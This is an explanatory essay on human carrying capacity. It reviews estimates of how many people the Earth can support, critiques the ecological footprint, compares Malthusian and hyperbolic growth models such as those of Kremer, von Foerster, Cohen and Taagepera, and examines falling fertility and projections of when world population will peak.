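Haubrock's point about shared trends concerned the paper's environmental results. From 1962 onwards, population size accounts for 91% to 93% of the variation in global temperature, but any two things that rise steadily will appear closely related. Bradshaw and his colleagues concede this and say they meant the correlations only as supporting evidence. They argue that their main result is safer because growth rates usually have less of a trend than totals. But growth rates fell from over 2% to under 1% while population rose every year, so their main result has the same problem.

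They also agree with Haubrock that "sustainable" depends on value judgments about acceptable levels of consumption, equality and environmental risk. They say the exact footprint target doesn't matter because any target below one Earth leaves the world overpopulated. That is true at today's consumption and technology, but the target determines whether the sustainable population is 2.35 billion or nearly twice that. Haubrock thought the title overstated the evidence, and they respond that it refers to sustainable capacity, not a fixed physical ceiling. He also complained that they put population ahead of institutions and technology. They reply mostly by counting papers to show that other researchers neglect population, but those counts don't show what slowed population growth.

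### Births, deaths and what could separate the explanations

Crowding cannot have slowed population growth through hunger and disease, because death rates would then have risen. Bradshaw and his colleagues found instead that life expectancy increased throughout the slowdown, while fertility fell. In *How are mortality rates affected by population density?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2013) likewise found no visible link between density and overall death rates in Canada, France, Japan and the United States. Young people's death rates were lower in denser places, up to about 300 inhabitants per square kilometre, and roughly constant above that.

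Crowding could still reduce births. Couples might have fewer children because homes are expensive, or because they expect their children to face more competition for good jobs. This would be Malthus's preventive check, and it is compatible with long lives and rising incomes.

There is some evidence that the slowdown is a sign of approaching carrying capacity. *Income and Sex Moderate the Association Between Population Density and Reproduction*, a study of 23 nations, cites several other studies that found lower fertility where density was higher. One explanation is that competition leads people to invest in education and plan further ahead. Bradshaw and his colleagues cite work by the demographers Wolfgang Lutz and Ren Qiang, who found a strong relationship across countries between fertility and the number of people per area of arable land, but only a weak one between density and population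 growth. Density can be more closely related to fertility than to growth because growth also depends on mortality, migration and the number of young adults.

Such comparisons are more useful than the global series because researchers can compare crowded and uncrowded places at the same date. But dense places also tend to be urban, and city-dwellers usually have more schooling and easier access to contraception. People who want large families may also move to where houses are cheaper. A convincing study would compare places with similar incomes, education and child mortality, and check whether fertility fell more where density rose more. A study of a density change unrelated to local fertility, such as a sudden arrival of refugees, would be better still. *The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* calls studies of density-dependent effects in human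 populations "surprisingly rare" and identifies only one, which found effects on deaths among the very young and the old.

Shrinking populations will eventually provide another test of whether crowding is holding births down. If it is, fertility should recover as the population falls. There is no reason to expect a recovery if families are small because of schooling, contraception and changed expectations. Japan's fertility is lower now than when its population began to shrink. This is evidence against crowding as the cause, although the population has fallen by only about 4% so far and Japan's cities are still crowded.

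## How many people can the Earth support?

People were estimating how many humans the Earth could support long before Bradshaw and his colleagues arrived at 2.5 billion. In 1679 the Dutch microscopist Antoni van Leeuwenhoek estimated that the habitable world was about 13,400 times the size of Holland, which had a million people, and concluded that the Earth could support 13.4 billion. In *One Planet, How Many People?* (2012), the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) points out that this works only if Holland was already full and the same things limit population everywhere. Holland wasn't full, since its two modern provinces have more than six million people, though they import much of their food.

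"How many people" can mean three things. The maximum population is the largest number who could be alive under a stated technology, with everyone on bare necessities. The sustainable population is the largest number who could live indefinitely at a stated standard without depleting or degrading the soil, water, fuel and climate they depend on, which is what carrying capacity means for people. The optimum population is the number that would be best, which depends on what one values. A population can stay well above the sustainable level for decades by depleting the resources it depends on. Even at the sustainable level, it may be more crowded than anyone would choose.

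### From hectares to people

The most common way to estimate how many people the Earth can support is to divide the most food the world could grow in a year by the least a person needs, as Joel Cohen describes in *How many people can the Earth support?* (2017). The biologist E. O. Wilson, quoted in Hot Air's *How many people can Earth support?* (2011), used a version of this method. He concluded that 1.4 billion hectares of arable land, producing about 2 billion tons of grain, would support about 10 billion vegetarians.

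Two billion tonnes of grain from 1.4 billion hectares is 1.43 tonnes per hectare. A tonne of grain holds about 3.5 million kilocalories, so a hectare yields about 5 million a year. A person who eats 2,500 kilocalories a day needs 912,500 a year, so each hectare feeds about 5.5 people and all the arable land feeds 7.7 billion. To reach Wilson's 10 billion, everyone would have to live on about 1,900 kilocalories a day, with no grain lost to pests or waste. That is below the average requirement of 2,000 to 2,500 that Cohen gives for most countries.

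The yield of 1.43 tonnes is low because it is the grain harvest divided by all arable land, including fields of cotton, vegetables and soya beans. Cereal fields average roughly 4 tonnes per hectare today, and very good ones produce 10. Diet matters as much as yield. Suppose it takes 7 kilocalories of grain to produce one of meat, milk or eggs. A person who gets a fifth of their calories from grain-fed animals and the rest directly from grain then uses 0.8 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.2 times as much grain as someone who eats only grain.

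| Average yield on all arable land | Everyone eats only grain | A fifth of calories from grain-fed animals | A third of calories from grain-fed animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 tonnes per hectare | 7.7 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 tonnes per hectare | 21 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| 10 tonnes per hectare | 54 | 24 | 18 |

(Figures are in billions of people, on 1.4 billion hectares at 2,500 kilocalories a day.)

The highest figure is 21 times the lowest, though both assume the same amount of land and the same food intake per person. Much of the world's arable land is too dry or too poor to reach the yields in the bottom row, and the table leaves out fertiliser and irrigation water. It also overstates how much arable land animal products require, because cattle and sheep can graze on land unsuitable for wheat.

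More careful studies find that diet has a smaller but still large effect. *Theoretical Limits to Growth* (Goff, 2025) describes a study by Peters and colleagues of how many people the farmland of the 48 contiguous American states could feed at current yields. They estimated 402 million on today's American diet and 807 million on a vegetarian diet with dairy.

The world already grows enough food for far more people than are alive today, if everyone were vegetarian. Cohen calculates that the annual cereal harvest of about 2.5 billion tonnes could provide enough calories for 10 to 12 billion people. In 2015–16, people ate 43% of the cereals, animals ate 36%, and most of the rest went to industry. Hundreds of millions of people still went hungry because they could not afford food.

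Cohen also rejects the method's assumption that food limits population, since growth is often fastest where food is scarcest. A food calculation can therefore set an upper limit on population, but it can't predict where growth will stop.

### Sixty-six answers and eleven questions

Cohen collected 66 published estimates for his 1995 book *How Many People Can the Earth Support?* *Can Earth support 4 billion people sustainably and well?* (Cohen, 2024) summarises what he found. Half of the estimates lay between 4 and 16 billion, but those from the later twentieth century ranged from under 1 billion to over 1,000 billion. The estimates spread out over time, whereas measurements of a constant of nature usually converge as methods improve. Cohen thought some were more political than scientific, since a high figure suggests that growth is no problem and a low one that there are already too many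 people.

He concluded that nobody can answer the question before settling at least 11 others. Some are about how well people will live on average and how much inequality they will accept. Others concern technology, political and economic institutions, family arrangements and the state of the environment. Several are easy to overlook, such as whether people will keep building cities on floodplains and in earthquake zones.

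The time horizon alone can change the answer several-fold. Cohen remarks that there will be plenty of oil for the next five years, but probably not for the next 500 with current technology. Over longer periods, climate matters too. For the past 12,000 years people have lived in a warm interval between ice ages. If the Earth could support only a billion people during an ice age, as Cohen supposes for the sake of argument, then the number it could support indefinitely might be a billion. Or people could choose to let their numbers rise to 8 billion or more in warm periods and fall in cold ones. Physics doesn't determine which of these is the Earth's carrying capacity.

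In *Reconsidering the Limits to World Population* (2004), Van den Bergh and Rietveld combined 94 population limits from 69 studies. The median was 7.7 billion, and the lower and upper bounds with current technology were 0.65 billion and 98 billion. They emphasised that population projections for 2050 exceeded several of their combined estimates.

A median is useful when many people have tried to measure the same thing and made errors in both directions. The researchers in this sample were measuring different things, so the median depends on how many of them happened to assume a meat diet or count only food. The world's population passed the median of 7.7 billion in about 2019, and there is no reason to think anything special happened then. The spread of the estimates is more informative because it shows how much the assumptions matter.

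### Where the extreme figures come from

The highest estimates come from researchers who consider a single, very plentiful resource. In 1967 the Dutch agronomist C. T. de Wit estimated that the sunlight falling on land could feed 1.02 trillion people through photosynthesis. Their food would contain only about half a per cent of the energy in that sunlight.

According to Goff, de Wit then allowed each person some land for purposes other than farming. With 750 square metres a head, the limit fell from about a trillion people to 146 billion, and with 1,500 it fell to 79 billion. The drop is steep because a person needs only about 130 square metres of farmland at de Wit's yields, so adding 750 for houses, roads and other uses multiplies the land per head almost sevenfold.

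Franck and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2011 with the most productive use of every region and got 282 billion. Sparing the rainforests and boreal forests cut this to 150 billion, and grazing animals on the pasture cut it to 96 billion. They did not check whether there would be enough fresh water, fertiliser or energy. Binder and colleagues did consider plant nutrients, and still found in 2020 that more than 200 billion people could live on the Earth with existing technology. But that is a maximum that leaves no allowance for wild species or a pleasant life. Some physicists have reached even higher estimates by treating body heat as the only limit.

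These researchers were applying Liebig's law of the minimum, which holds that growth depends on whichever necessity is scarcest. An estimate that considers only sunlight is an upper bound at best, because water or phosphorus may run short first. Cohen also objected, in Goff's summary, that resources interact and people adapt. Irrigation changes how much land a person needs, for example, and a threatened shortage encourages people to find substitutes.

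### The ecological footprint

The lowest estimates usually come from people who ask how much humanity can take from nature without degrading it. Their main tool is the ecological footprint, which Bradshaw and his colleagues used. The Canadian ecologist William Rees introduced it in 1992 and developed it with Mathis Wackernagel. *The Shoe Fits, but the Footprint is Larger than Earth* (Rees and Wackernagel, 2013) describes it as an estimate of the land and water that people need to produce what they consume and to absorb their carbon waste.

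To calculate an ecological footprint, analysts divide the amount of each product by its yield per hectare, then weight the hectares so that fertile cropland counts for more than rough pasture. They do this for cropland, grazing land, forests, fishing grounds and built-up land. They add the area of forest that would be needed to absorb the carbon dioxide emissions that the oceans don't take up. They then compare the total with the productive area that exists.

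The weak point of the ecological footprint is how it counts carbon. Lee, Chai and Wu (2021), in *Taiwan's ecological footprint and overshoot day*, estimated that carbon makes up about 60% of the world's footprint. If humanity uses 1.7 Earths, carbon accounts for about 1.0 and everything else for 0.7. Blomqvist, Brook and colleagues (2013), in *Does the Shoe Fit?*, concluded that the whole global deficit consists of carbon emissions converted into the hypothetical forest needed to absorb them, and that the measure was too misleading for serious use.

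The size of that imaginary forest depends on how much carbon a hectare of trees absorbs in a year. At twice the assumed rate, humanity would be using 1.2 Earths, and at a little more than three times the rate, the deficit would vanish. *The Ecological Footprint Remains a Misleading Metric of Global Sustainability* (2013), a rejoinder to Rees and Wackernagel by Blomqvist and his colleagues, makes the same point with plantations of fast-growing trees. Old forests may absorb very little, and as the assumed rate approaches zero, the number of Earths grows without limit.

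Counting carbon dioxide emissions in the ecological footprint greatly lowers estimates of sustainable population. With those emissions included, a target of one Earth gives 4.7 billion people. If today's 8 billion people kept their diets, houses and clothes but got all their energy without emitting carbon dioxide, the footprint would be about 0.7 Earths, and the same method would give nearly 12 billion.

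The carbon deficit still reflects a real problem, since carbon dioxide is accumulating in the air. The footprint can also understate overuse. It counts the cropland farmers use and the harvests they get, so a farm that is draining its aquifer looks the same as one that could continue for centuries. A world without carbon emissions could pass the footprint test while wearing out its soil.

The answer also depends on the income people are assumed to have. *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals* takes $20,000 a year per person, at 2011 prices, as an acceptable standard of living, and holds the combined stock of natural and man-made capital fixed so that people do no further damage to nature. A cruder calculation shows why this leads to a small population. In 2019 the world's 7.7 billion people had an average income of about $16,000. If their output has to fall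 by a factor of 1.7 to fit within one Earth, there is enough for 3.6 billion people at $20,000 each, 7.2 billion at $10,000 or 1.8 billion at $40,000. All three populations are equally sustainable by this measure, so choosing between them means deciding which is best.

### Using up the Earth or enlarging it

In *Overshoot* (2023), Rees argues that people already consume renewable resources faster than ecosystems replace them and release more waste than ecosystems can absorb. The population has risen eightfold in two centuries, while fossil energy use has risen more than 1,300-fold. Rees wants humanity to shrink to around 2 billion. In *We know how many people the earth can support* (2020), Christopher Tucker, chairman of the American Geographical Society, puts the limit at 3 billion industrialised people, "give or take a billion".

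Tucker and Rees both think that replacing fossil fuels wouldn't be enough. Tucker suggests that carbon may be only about a tenth of humanity's total footprint, but the standard accounts put it at 60% and show no deficit when it is excluded. He may be right that the accounts miss a great deal, but his article leaves the calculation to his book, so readers can't check the 3 billion figure from the article alone. Rees argues that replacing even 45% of fossil fuel use by 2030 would mean installing more than the world's existing stock of wind and solar power every year for seven years. That is a good reason to doubt the timetable, but it is little evidence of how many people the Earth could support in 2150.

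Ted Nordhaus, a co-founder of the Breakthrough Institute, an energy and environment think tank, argues that the Earth has no fixed carrying capacity for humans. The ecologist Erle Ellis, who co-wrote the footprint critique with Nordhaus and Blomqvist, has argued that people have raised the capacity of their land since prehistory by changing how they use it. On this view, an estimate based on today's farms and power stations could prove too low, as one based on hunting and gathering would have. Nordhaus adds that each unit of economic growth in developed economies now takes less energy and material than the last.

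The writer Richard Heinberg replies in Undark's *Ted Nordhaus Is Wrong* that much of what is credited to technology came from cheap fossil energy, and that people also cleared forests, emptied fisheries and mined ores that cannot be replaced. He attributes most of the apparent fall in resource use to accounting errors. But he agrees with Nordhaus that carrying capacity isn't fixed, and says people are now reducing it.

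So the two sides disagree mainly about whether people can replace what they are using up before it runs out. Synthetic fertiliser replaced dwindling deposits of guano and nitrate, and solar panels can replace coal, but nothing replaces an extinct species, and a drained aquifer may take thousands of years to refill. *Population and Climate Change* reports a survey of demographers in which 31% agreed that the world's population already exceeds the Earth's carrying capacity and 45% disagreed. The shares were similar in 2009.

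The philosopher Philip Cafaro argues that sustainability should be judged by present consumption and technology, because people have never shown much willingness to restrain either. In *A new definition of global overpopulation, explained and applied* (2026), he calls the world overpopulated if people are seriously degrading the ecosystems that future generations need, or threatening a mass extinction. His definition also requires that large numbers are part of the cause and that a smaller population would make the harm significantly easier to avoid. Taking other species into account lowers the acceptable population, since conservation biologists think that protecting 85% to 90% of species would require keeping intensive human use out of half the planet.

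Cafaro's definition avoids Cohen's problem by not requiring a number, but it also does not specify where a decline should stop. A small population also does not guarantee that the harm will end. Two billion people emitting carbon dioxide at the current American average would produce about three-quarters of the world's current emissions from fossil fuels.

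## What happens to the curve if more people raise carrying capacity?

Ellis argues that people keep raising what their land can support, whereas the logistic equation assumes that this limit, K, never changes. If a larger population clears more fields and invents more, K rises with it, and growth can speed up where the logistic curve would slow down.

### A ceiling made of land, technology and custom

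Suppose a country's output Y depends on its technology A, its land L and its population P (economists write P where ecologists write N):

Y = A L^a P^(1−a)

The exponent a is land's share, the fraction of output that goes to landowners when land earns its market rent. Doubling both land and people would double output, but the amount of land is fixed. Income per head, y, is therefore

y = Y/P = A (L/P)^a

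which falls as P rises. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, calls one-third a generous estimate of a, because landlords in sharecropping contracts usually took less than half the crop. With a = 1/3, twice as many people on the same land produce 59% more, and each of them has 21% less.

Population grows while income is above subsistence, y*, and shrinks while it is below. It settles where y = y*, which gives

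P* = L (A/y*)^(1/a)

This formula for K expresses the Malthusian limit. With a = 1/3, a 10% improvement in technology (A) eventually raises the population by 33% and leaves income where it was. Custom matters as much as technology. If couples insist on twice the income before they start a family, the same land supports an eighth as many people. Kremer notes that the population roughly follows a logistic curve as long as A stays fixed.

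### Did preindustrial people live at the limit?

Gregory Clark's *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* argues that Malthusian limits held everywhere until about 1800. Humanity grew from perhaps 100,000 people in 130,000 BC to 770 million in 1800, an average of 2.005 children per woman surviving to adulthood. In western Europe between 1300 and 1800, the figure ranged from 1.93 in Iceland, whose population nearly halved, to 2.095 in Norway, whose population more than doubled. England's was 2.049. At 2.5, its population would have grown from 5.8 million to roughly 240 million over those 500 years.

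Something clearly held growth down, but these figures can't show that it was scarcity. Any population that neither grew rapidly nor died out over many centuries must have averaged about two surviving children per woman, whether hunger, late marriage or repeated plagues kept the average there.

Wages are better evidence. An unskilled English farm worker earned about 18 pounds of wheat a day in 1400, some fifty years after the Black Death, and about nine pounds in 1650, when the population had grown back. Fewer people on the same land earned more, as the formula implies. Both wages were well above the two pounds of wheat a day that would have kept a labourer fit for work. After 1650 English technology improved, but the population grew with it, and real wages did not rise between 1770 and 1817.

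England's population was stable in both 1400 and 1650, so Clark has to count the wages of both years as subsistence income, even though one was twice the other. He explains the difference by arguing that birth and death rates at a given income can shift. Recurrent plague, for example, raises the income at which births match deaths, so it makes the survivors richer. That may be right, but if any wage at which the population is stable counts as subsistence, wages and population totals alone can hardly refute the Malthusian theory.

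Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested the Malthusian prediction that better technology raises population density but not income, comparing countries over the years 1 to 1500. Because dense populations may invent more, they used the date farming began in each region as a proxy for its technology, as Collins explains in *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology*. That date depended largely on the wild plants and animals nearby. Places with better technology or more fertile land had much denser populations but not significantly higher incomes. The result held after they allowed for geography and climate, and also with a more direct measure of technology.

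The income figures are the weak point in this test. A difference can fail to reach significance because it is zero or because the data are too rough to reveal it. Ashraf and Galor used estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, who put income per head in AD 1 at $450 in western Europe and $400 in Japan. If an estimator starts everyone near the same floor, similar estimates are weak evidence that incomes were actually similar.

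Maddison's later figures are also the main reason to doubt the strict theory, because he estimated that western European income had risen to $1,232 by 1820. Clark replies that Maddison assumed better technology must have made people richer. Even if Maddison is right, income rose by an average of only about 0.06% a year, too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime.

Other historians dispute how often scarcity checked population growth. ACOUP's objection that wars and epidemics often struck before populations reached their limit applies here too. Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda, whom Ashraf and Galor cite, found that bad harvests in England killed many people in the Middle Ages but far fewer by 1650, around the time that parishes began systematic poor relief. The evidence therefore supports the claim that population growth absorbed most of the gains from better technology before 1800, but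 it does not show that most populations were at their limits in most centuries.

### From more people to more ideas

So far technological change has been left unexplained. The Danish economist Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that crowding causes it, because farmers who run short of land have to adopt methods that produce more per acre. In Clark's example of a fifty-acre farm, one man alone would graze cattle, a few more workers could plough for grain, and a crowd could hoe vegetables by hand. Around 1800 an acre in coastal China or Japan could support a family, while England had nearly 20 acres for each farm worker.

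Kremer doubts that need is the main cause of invention. If it were, people should have invented less as they grew richer, but over most of history incomes and the pace of invention rose together. He prefers the argument, made by the economists Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon, that a larger population has more potential inventors. Inventing a better plough takes the same work whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million.

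If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea whatever the size of the population, technology grows at a rate proportional to P. Since P* varies with A^(1/a), population grows 1/a times as fast as technology. With g for each person's inventiveness:

growth rate of A = gP

growth rate of P = (g/a)P, so dP/dt = (g/a)P²

If more people raise carrying capacity, growth can become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate per head rises in proportion to the population instead of falling in a straight line as it does on a logistic curve. If one billion people grow at 0.5% a year, two billion grow at 1% and four billion at 2%. The first doubling takes 100 years, the second 50 and the third 25, so an infinite number of doublings would fit into 200 years.

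Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. The growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points with each additional billion people, and a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation in the growth rate. Bradshaw and his colleagues found a similar slope for 1800 to 1949.

The fit depends heavily on the last two centuries, though. Starting from Kremer's figure of 170 million people in AD 1, his line gives about 1.5 billion by the year 1000, but his table lists 265 million. Clark's reconstruction of English farming also fits the theory poorly, since it shows no technical progress between 1200 and 1650.

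Kremer's other test compares regions that rising seas cut off from one another after the last ice age: the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Regions with more land, and so presumably more people at the start, later had faster technical progress and population growth. This counts against the idea that technology advances independently of population size. But there are only a few such regions, and the largest also had the most species worth domesticating.

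### The Friday when population was due to become infinite

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois had fitted a curve of this type in 1960, using population estimates that went back about two thousand years. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, gives their equation, which in billions of people, with t as the year, is

P = 179 / (2026.9 − t)^0.99

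The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, and von Foerster and his colleagues gave the date as Friday 13 November. Von Foerster wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), he did not really believe this and wanted to draw attention to how fast the population was growing.

| Year | Von Foerster's equation | Actual population |
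|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26 | 7.9 |

(Figures are in billions.)

For more than thirty years, world population was higher than the equation predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that this was still true in 1994. The growth rate had stopped following the curve much earlier. The equation predicted that it would rise from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990, but by then the actual rate had fallen well below 2%. On 13 November 2026, when the equation predicted an infinite population, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

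Kremer explains the departure by dropping the assumption that population adjusts instantly to technology, since women can have only so many children. He estimates that a population of eight billion would have to grow by more than 4% a year to keep its own inventions from raising incomes, which hardly any country has managed through births alone. Once technology improves too fast for population to keep up, incomes rise, and at high incomes people have smaller families. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1998) also explains the slowdown in population growth without crowding. In its model, the economy moves on its own from a Malthusian regime, through a period when population and income both grow, to one in which fertility falls.

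### Cohen's moving ceiling

Joel Cohen, the collector of the 66 estimates, took a different approach in 1995. He kept Verhulst's idea that growth depends on the room left and let each new person change the amount of room:

dP/dt = rP(K − P)

dK/dt = c × dP/dt

K − P is the number of vacant places. The growth rate per head is r times this number, so r is scaled differently from Verhulst's. Each additional person fills one place and creates c new ones. Cohen named c after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French philosopher who trusted human ingenuity to overcome shortages. If c is above 1, vacancies multiply and growth accelerates. If c equals 1, vacancies stay constant and growth is exponential. If c is below 1, vacancies run out and the population follows an S-shaped curve.

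The island from earlier, with 1,000 settlers and room at first for 10,000, shows how much depends on c.

| c | Population in year 27 | Population in year 110 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2,390 | 6,600 | Levels off at 7,000 |
| 0 | 2,470 | 9,000 | Levels off at 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,550 | 14,900 | Levels off at 19,000 |
| 0.9 | 2,620 | 34,400 | Levels off at 91,000 |
| 1 | 2,640 | 52,500 | Grows exponentially |
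| 1.1 | 2,660 | 112,000 | Infinite in year 126 |

When c is below 1, the population follows an exact logistic curve that levels off at (K₀ − cP₀)/(1 − c), where K₀ and P₀ are the starting values. With c = 0.5, a forecaster could fit Verhulst's equation perfectly and report a fixed carrying capacity of 19,000, although capacity was 10,000 when the settlers landed and rose every year afterwards. A good logistic fit is therefore no evidence that K is constant. After 27 years, the forecaster would struggle to tell whether an island's population will level off at 7,000 or grow without limit.

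DASIL, a data laboratory at Grinnell College, considers a value of c between 0 and 1 the most realistic for humans. But no constant value fits history, because world growth first sped up and then slowed. Cohen therefore let c equal 3.7 billion divided by the population, P, an approach Miller works through in *Population growth and the earth's human carrying capacity*. Each additional person then has a smaller share of the Earth's resources to work with and adds less capacity than the one before. c drops below 1 when the population passes 3.7 billion, as it did around 1970.

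This version starts in AD 1 with 252 million people and a carrying capacity only 0.8 million higher. It stays within 25% of the historical estimates up to 1995, except in the thirteenth century, and levels off at 17 billion. Cohen calculated in steps of 20 years, and solving the same equations continuously lowers the ceiling to about 15.5 billion.

In *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* (2014), the anthropologist Aaron Stutz refitted the model to population figures for 1750 to 2012. The best-fitting constant rose from 3.7 billion to tens of billions. This version fits the past more closely and projects 59 billion people in 2100 and 286 billion by 2500. Stutz then added a term for capacity lost to consumption, which grows faster than the population, so that beyond some size each additional person lowers K. With two more constants to adjust, he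 could match the UN's projections for this century. In that version the plateau is precarious because any further growth lowers K.

### Taagepera's loop

The political scientist Rein Taagepera objected that in Cohen's illustration carrying capacity was five or six times the actual population from 1550 to 1800. A population can grow by 2% a year, so it could have filled that gap in about 90 years. In his own equations, more people develop technology faster, better technology raises capacity towards an ultimate limit set by land area, and the population grows towards that capacity.

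Taagepera couldn't solve these equations directly, so he looked for a formula that would approximate the solution:

P = 3.83 / [ln(1.28 + E)]^0.70, where E = e^((1980 − t)/22.9)

Long before 1980, E is very large and its logarithm is (1980 − t)/22.9, so the curve is close to hyperbolic. After 1980, E shrinks towards zero and the population approaches a ceiling of 10.2 billion. The curve levels off much more abruptly than a logistic one. The population takes 120 years to grow from 10% to 25% of the ceiling but only 26 years to grow from 75% to 90%, whereas on a logistic curve the two would take equally long.

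The formula is within about 5% of most estimates since AD 400, though it is a fifth too low for 1200, before the Black Death. It has also been close since he published it. For the start of 2024 it gives 7.9 billion people and growth of about 70 million a year, while the actual figures were 8.13 billion and nearly 69 million.

That is a good record for ten years, but a formula of this type has to level off somewhere, so fitting it to the data could only determine where. It also cannot turn downwards, although the UN expects the population to peak in the 2080s. It fits badly before AD 400, giving 13 times too many people for 10,000 BC. Taagepera suspects that an earlier cycle of growth had levelled off around AD 1 and accepts that another could begin. He attributes the present slowdown to higher living standards and contraception, neither of which is in his equations.

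Models fitted to much the same history give ceilings of 10.2 billion, 17 billion and 286 billion. Past data can't reveal a ceiling in Kremer's extended model, because the outcome depends on how many children people have once they are far richer than anyone in the historical record. The population grows without limit if births still exceed deaths at very high incomes, and shrinks towards zero if births fall short, regardless of how many people the Earth could support.

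## Does falling fertility make population limit itself?

World fertility has fallen from about five births per woman in 1950 to a little above two, and two-thirds of people live in countries where it is below replacement, as the economists Geruso and Spears (2026) report in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*. This suggests that the population could stop growing long before it reaches a Malthusian limit such as famine or a shortage of land, because people choose smaller families as they become richer and better educated and get reliable contraception.

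There is strong evidence that falling fertility will end population growth, but much less that the population will then stay level. At the fertility rates common in rich countries today, it would halve every two or three generations.

### Why families became smaller

Lehman and his colleagues attributed smaller families to lower child mortality, contraception, and women's education and paid work. Our World in Data's *The global decline of the fertility rate* also emphasises cost. Children became more expensive to raise as school replaced work on farms and in factories, and women now lose more in wages when they spend time looking after them.

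Economists have found evidence for these causes in particular places. Rising school enrolment cut fertility by about a fifth in mid-nineteenth-century Prussia. A 12% rise in American women's wages between 1980 and 1992 accounts for about 0.15 fewer children per woman. When Namibia and Brazil extended old-age pensions in the 1990s, women had at least one fewer child, presumably because parents relied less on their children for support in old age. The effect of child deaths is less clear. Across 119 countries after 1950, a 1% fall in mortality was associated with a 0.14% fall in births, but an economist who modelled late nineteenth-century England found almost no effect.

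The evidence on contraception is also mixed. The pill accounts for about 40% of the fall in births among married American women between 1955 and 1965, and family planning programmes in poorer countries reduced births by 5% to 35%. But in a recent randomised trial in Burkina Faso, free contraception had almost no effect on births. Contraception probably reduces births most where couples already want fewer children than they are having.

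In *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation calculated that world fertility in 2100 would be 1.52 births per woman if countries met the UN's goals for schooling and contraception, and 2.59 if progress were slow. They assumed in their model that education and contraception drive fertility, so the figures don't test whether they do.

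India is hard to fit into any simple account of falling fertility. Its total fertility rate is about 2.0, although Indian women still have their children young and few of them have paid jobs. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Long-term population projections* that Indian parents may be having fewer children to spend more on each one.

A country's income is a poor guide to when its birth rate starts to fall. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026), in *Demographic Transitions*, estimated the start and end of each country's decline from records going back more than 250 years. In the late twentieth century, countries began the transition at very different income levels, and at a given income a country was more likely to begin if its neighbours or culturally similar countries had already done so. The declines have also become faster. Denmark's birth rate fell by about 0.2 births per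 thousand people a year between 1886 and 1983, and Turkey's fell three times as fast between 1959 and 2009. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner conclude that people learn small-family norms from one another. Their results fit that explanation well, but neighbouring countries also tend to get schools, roads and clinics at about the same time.

A popular explanation for the recent decline is that more women have no children at all. In *Childless or Child-fewer?* (2025), Geruso and Spears tested it by writing cohort fertility as a product:

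cohort fertility = share of women with children × average number of children per mother

In rich countries, women in the latest cohorts had 0.25 fewer births on average than women born 20 years earlier. Childlessness accounted for 0.09 of the decline and smaller families among mothers for 0.16. In 12 of 31 countries, even mothers averaged fewer than 2.1 children, so fertility would be below replacement if every woman had children. This makes recovery harder to imagine, since persuading more people to become parents wouldn't be enough there.

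The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine argue in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* that short-term changes in incomes or prices can't explain such a widespread fall in fertility, and that adults now give parenthood a lower priority. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick reach a similar view in *Terra Incognita*, which Aris (2026) describes in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. They considered income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanisation, and found that none fits a decline that is now steepest in low- and middle-income countries and among less educated women. They suggest that the cause is modernity itself, because large organisations and formal qualifications make it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

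They call this a conjecture. It is difficult to test because almost every country has been modernising at the same time. But it helps explain how fertility can drop so far without any dramatic change in people's lives. A fall from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman is equivalent to every second woman having one child fewer.

### When the population might peak

The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

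Growth will continue for another half-century or so because the world has so many young people, an effect that demographers call momentum. The number of women aged 15 to 49 will rise from nearly 2 billion to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s. The UN attributes about 1.4 billion people, or 79% of the growth it expects by 2054, to momentum.

In October 2026 the UN Population Division's website still listed the 2024 edition as current, and *Demographic and Contraceptive Research Technology and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics* (Engelman, 2026) gives mid-2027 as the expected date of the next one. The last three editions have moved in the same direction. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), the 2019 edition projected that the population would reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing, and the 2022 edition was the first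 to project a peak this century.

Other forecasters expect an earlier peak. IHME's 2020 forecast put it around 2064, as MoneyWeek reported in *How the dearth of babies will affect the global economy*, largely because IHME expected fertility in sub-Saharan Africa to fall faster than the UN did. Samir KC of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) has extended his institute's projections to 2300. In his central scenario, described in IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), the population peaks around 2080 and then falls to 4.2 billion by 2300.

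| Projection | Peak | Date of peak | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 2019 | None this century | – | 10.9 |
| UN, 2022 | 10.4 | 2086 | 10.3 |
| UN, 2024 | 10.3 | 2084 | 10.2 |
| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 | 2064 | 8.8 |
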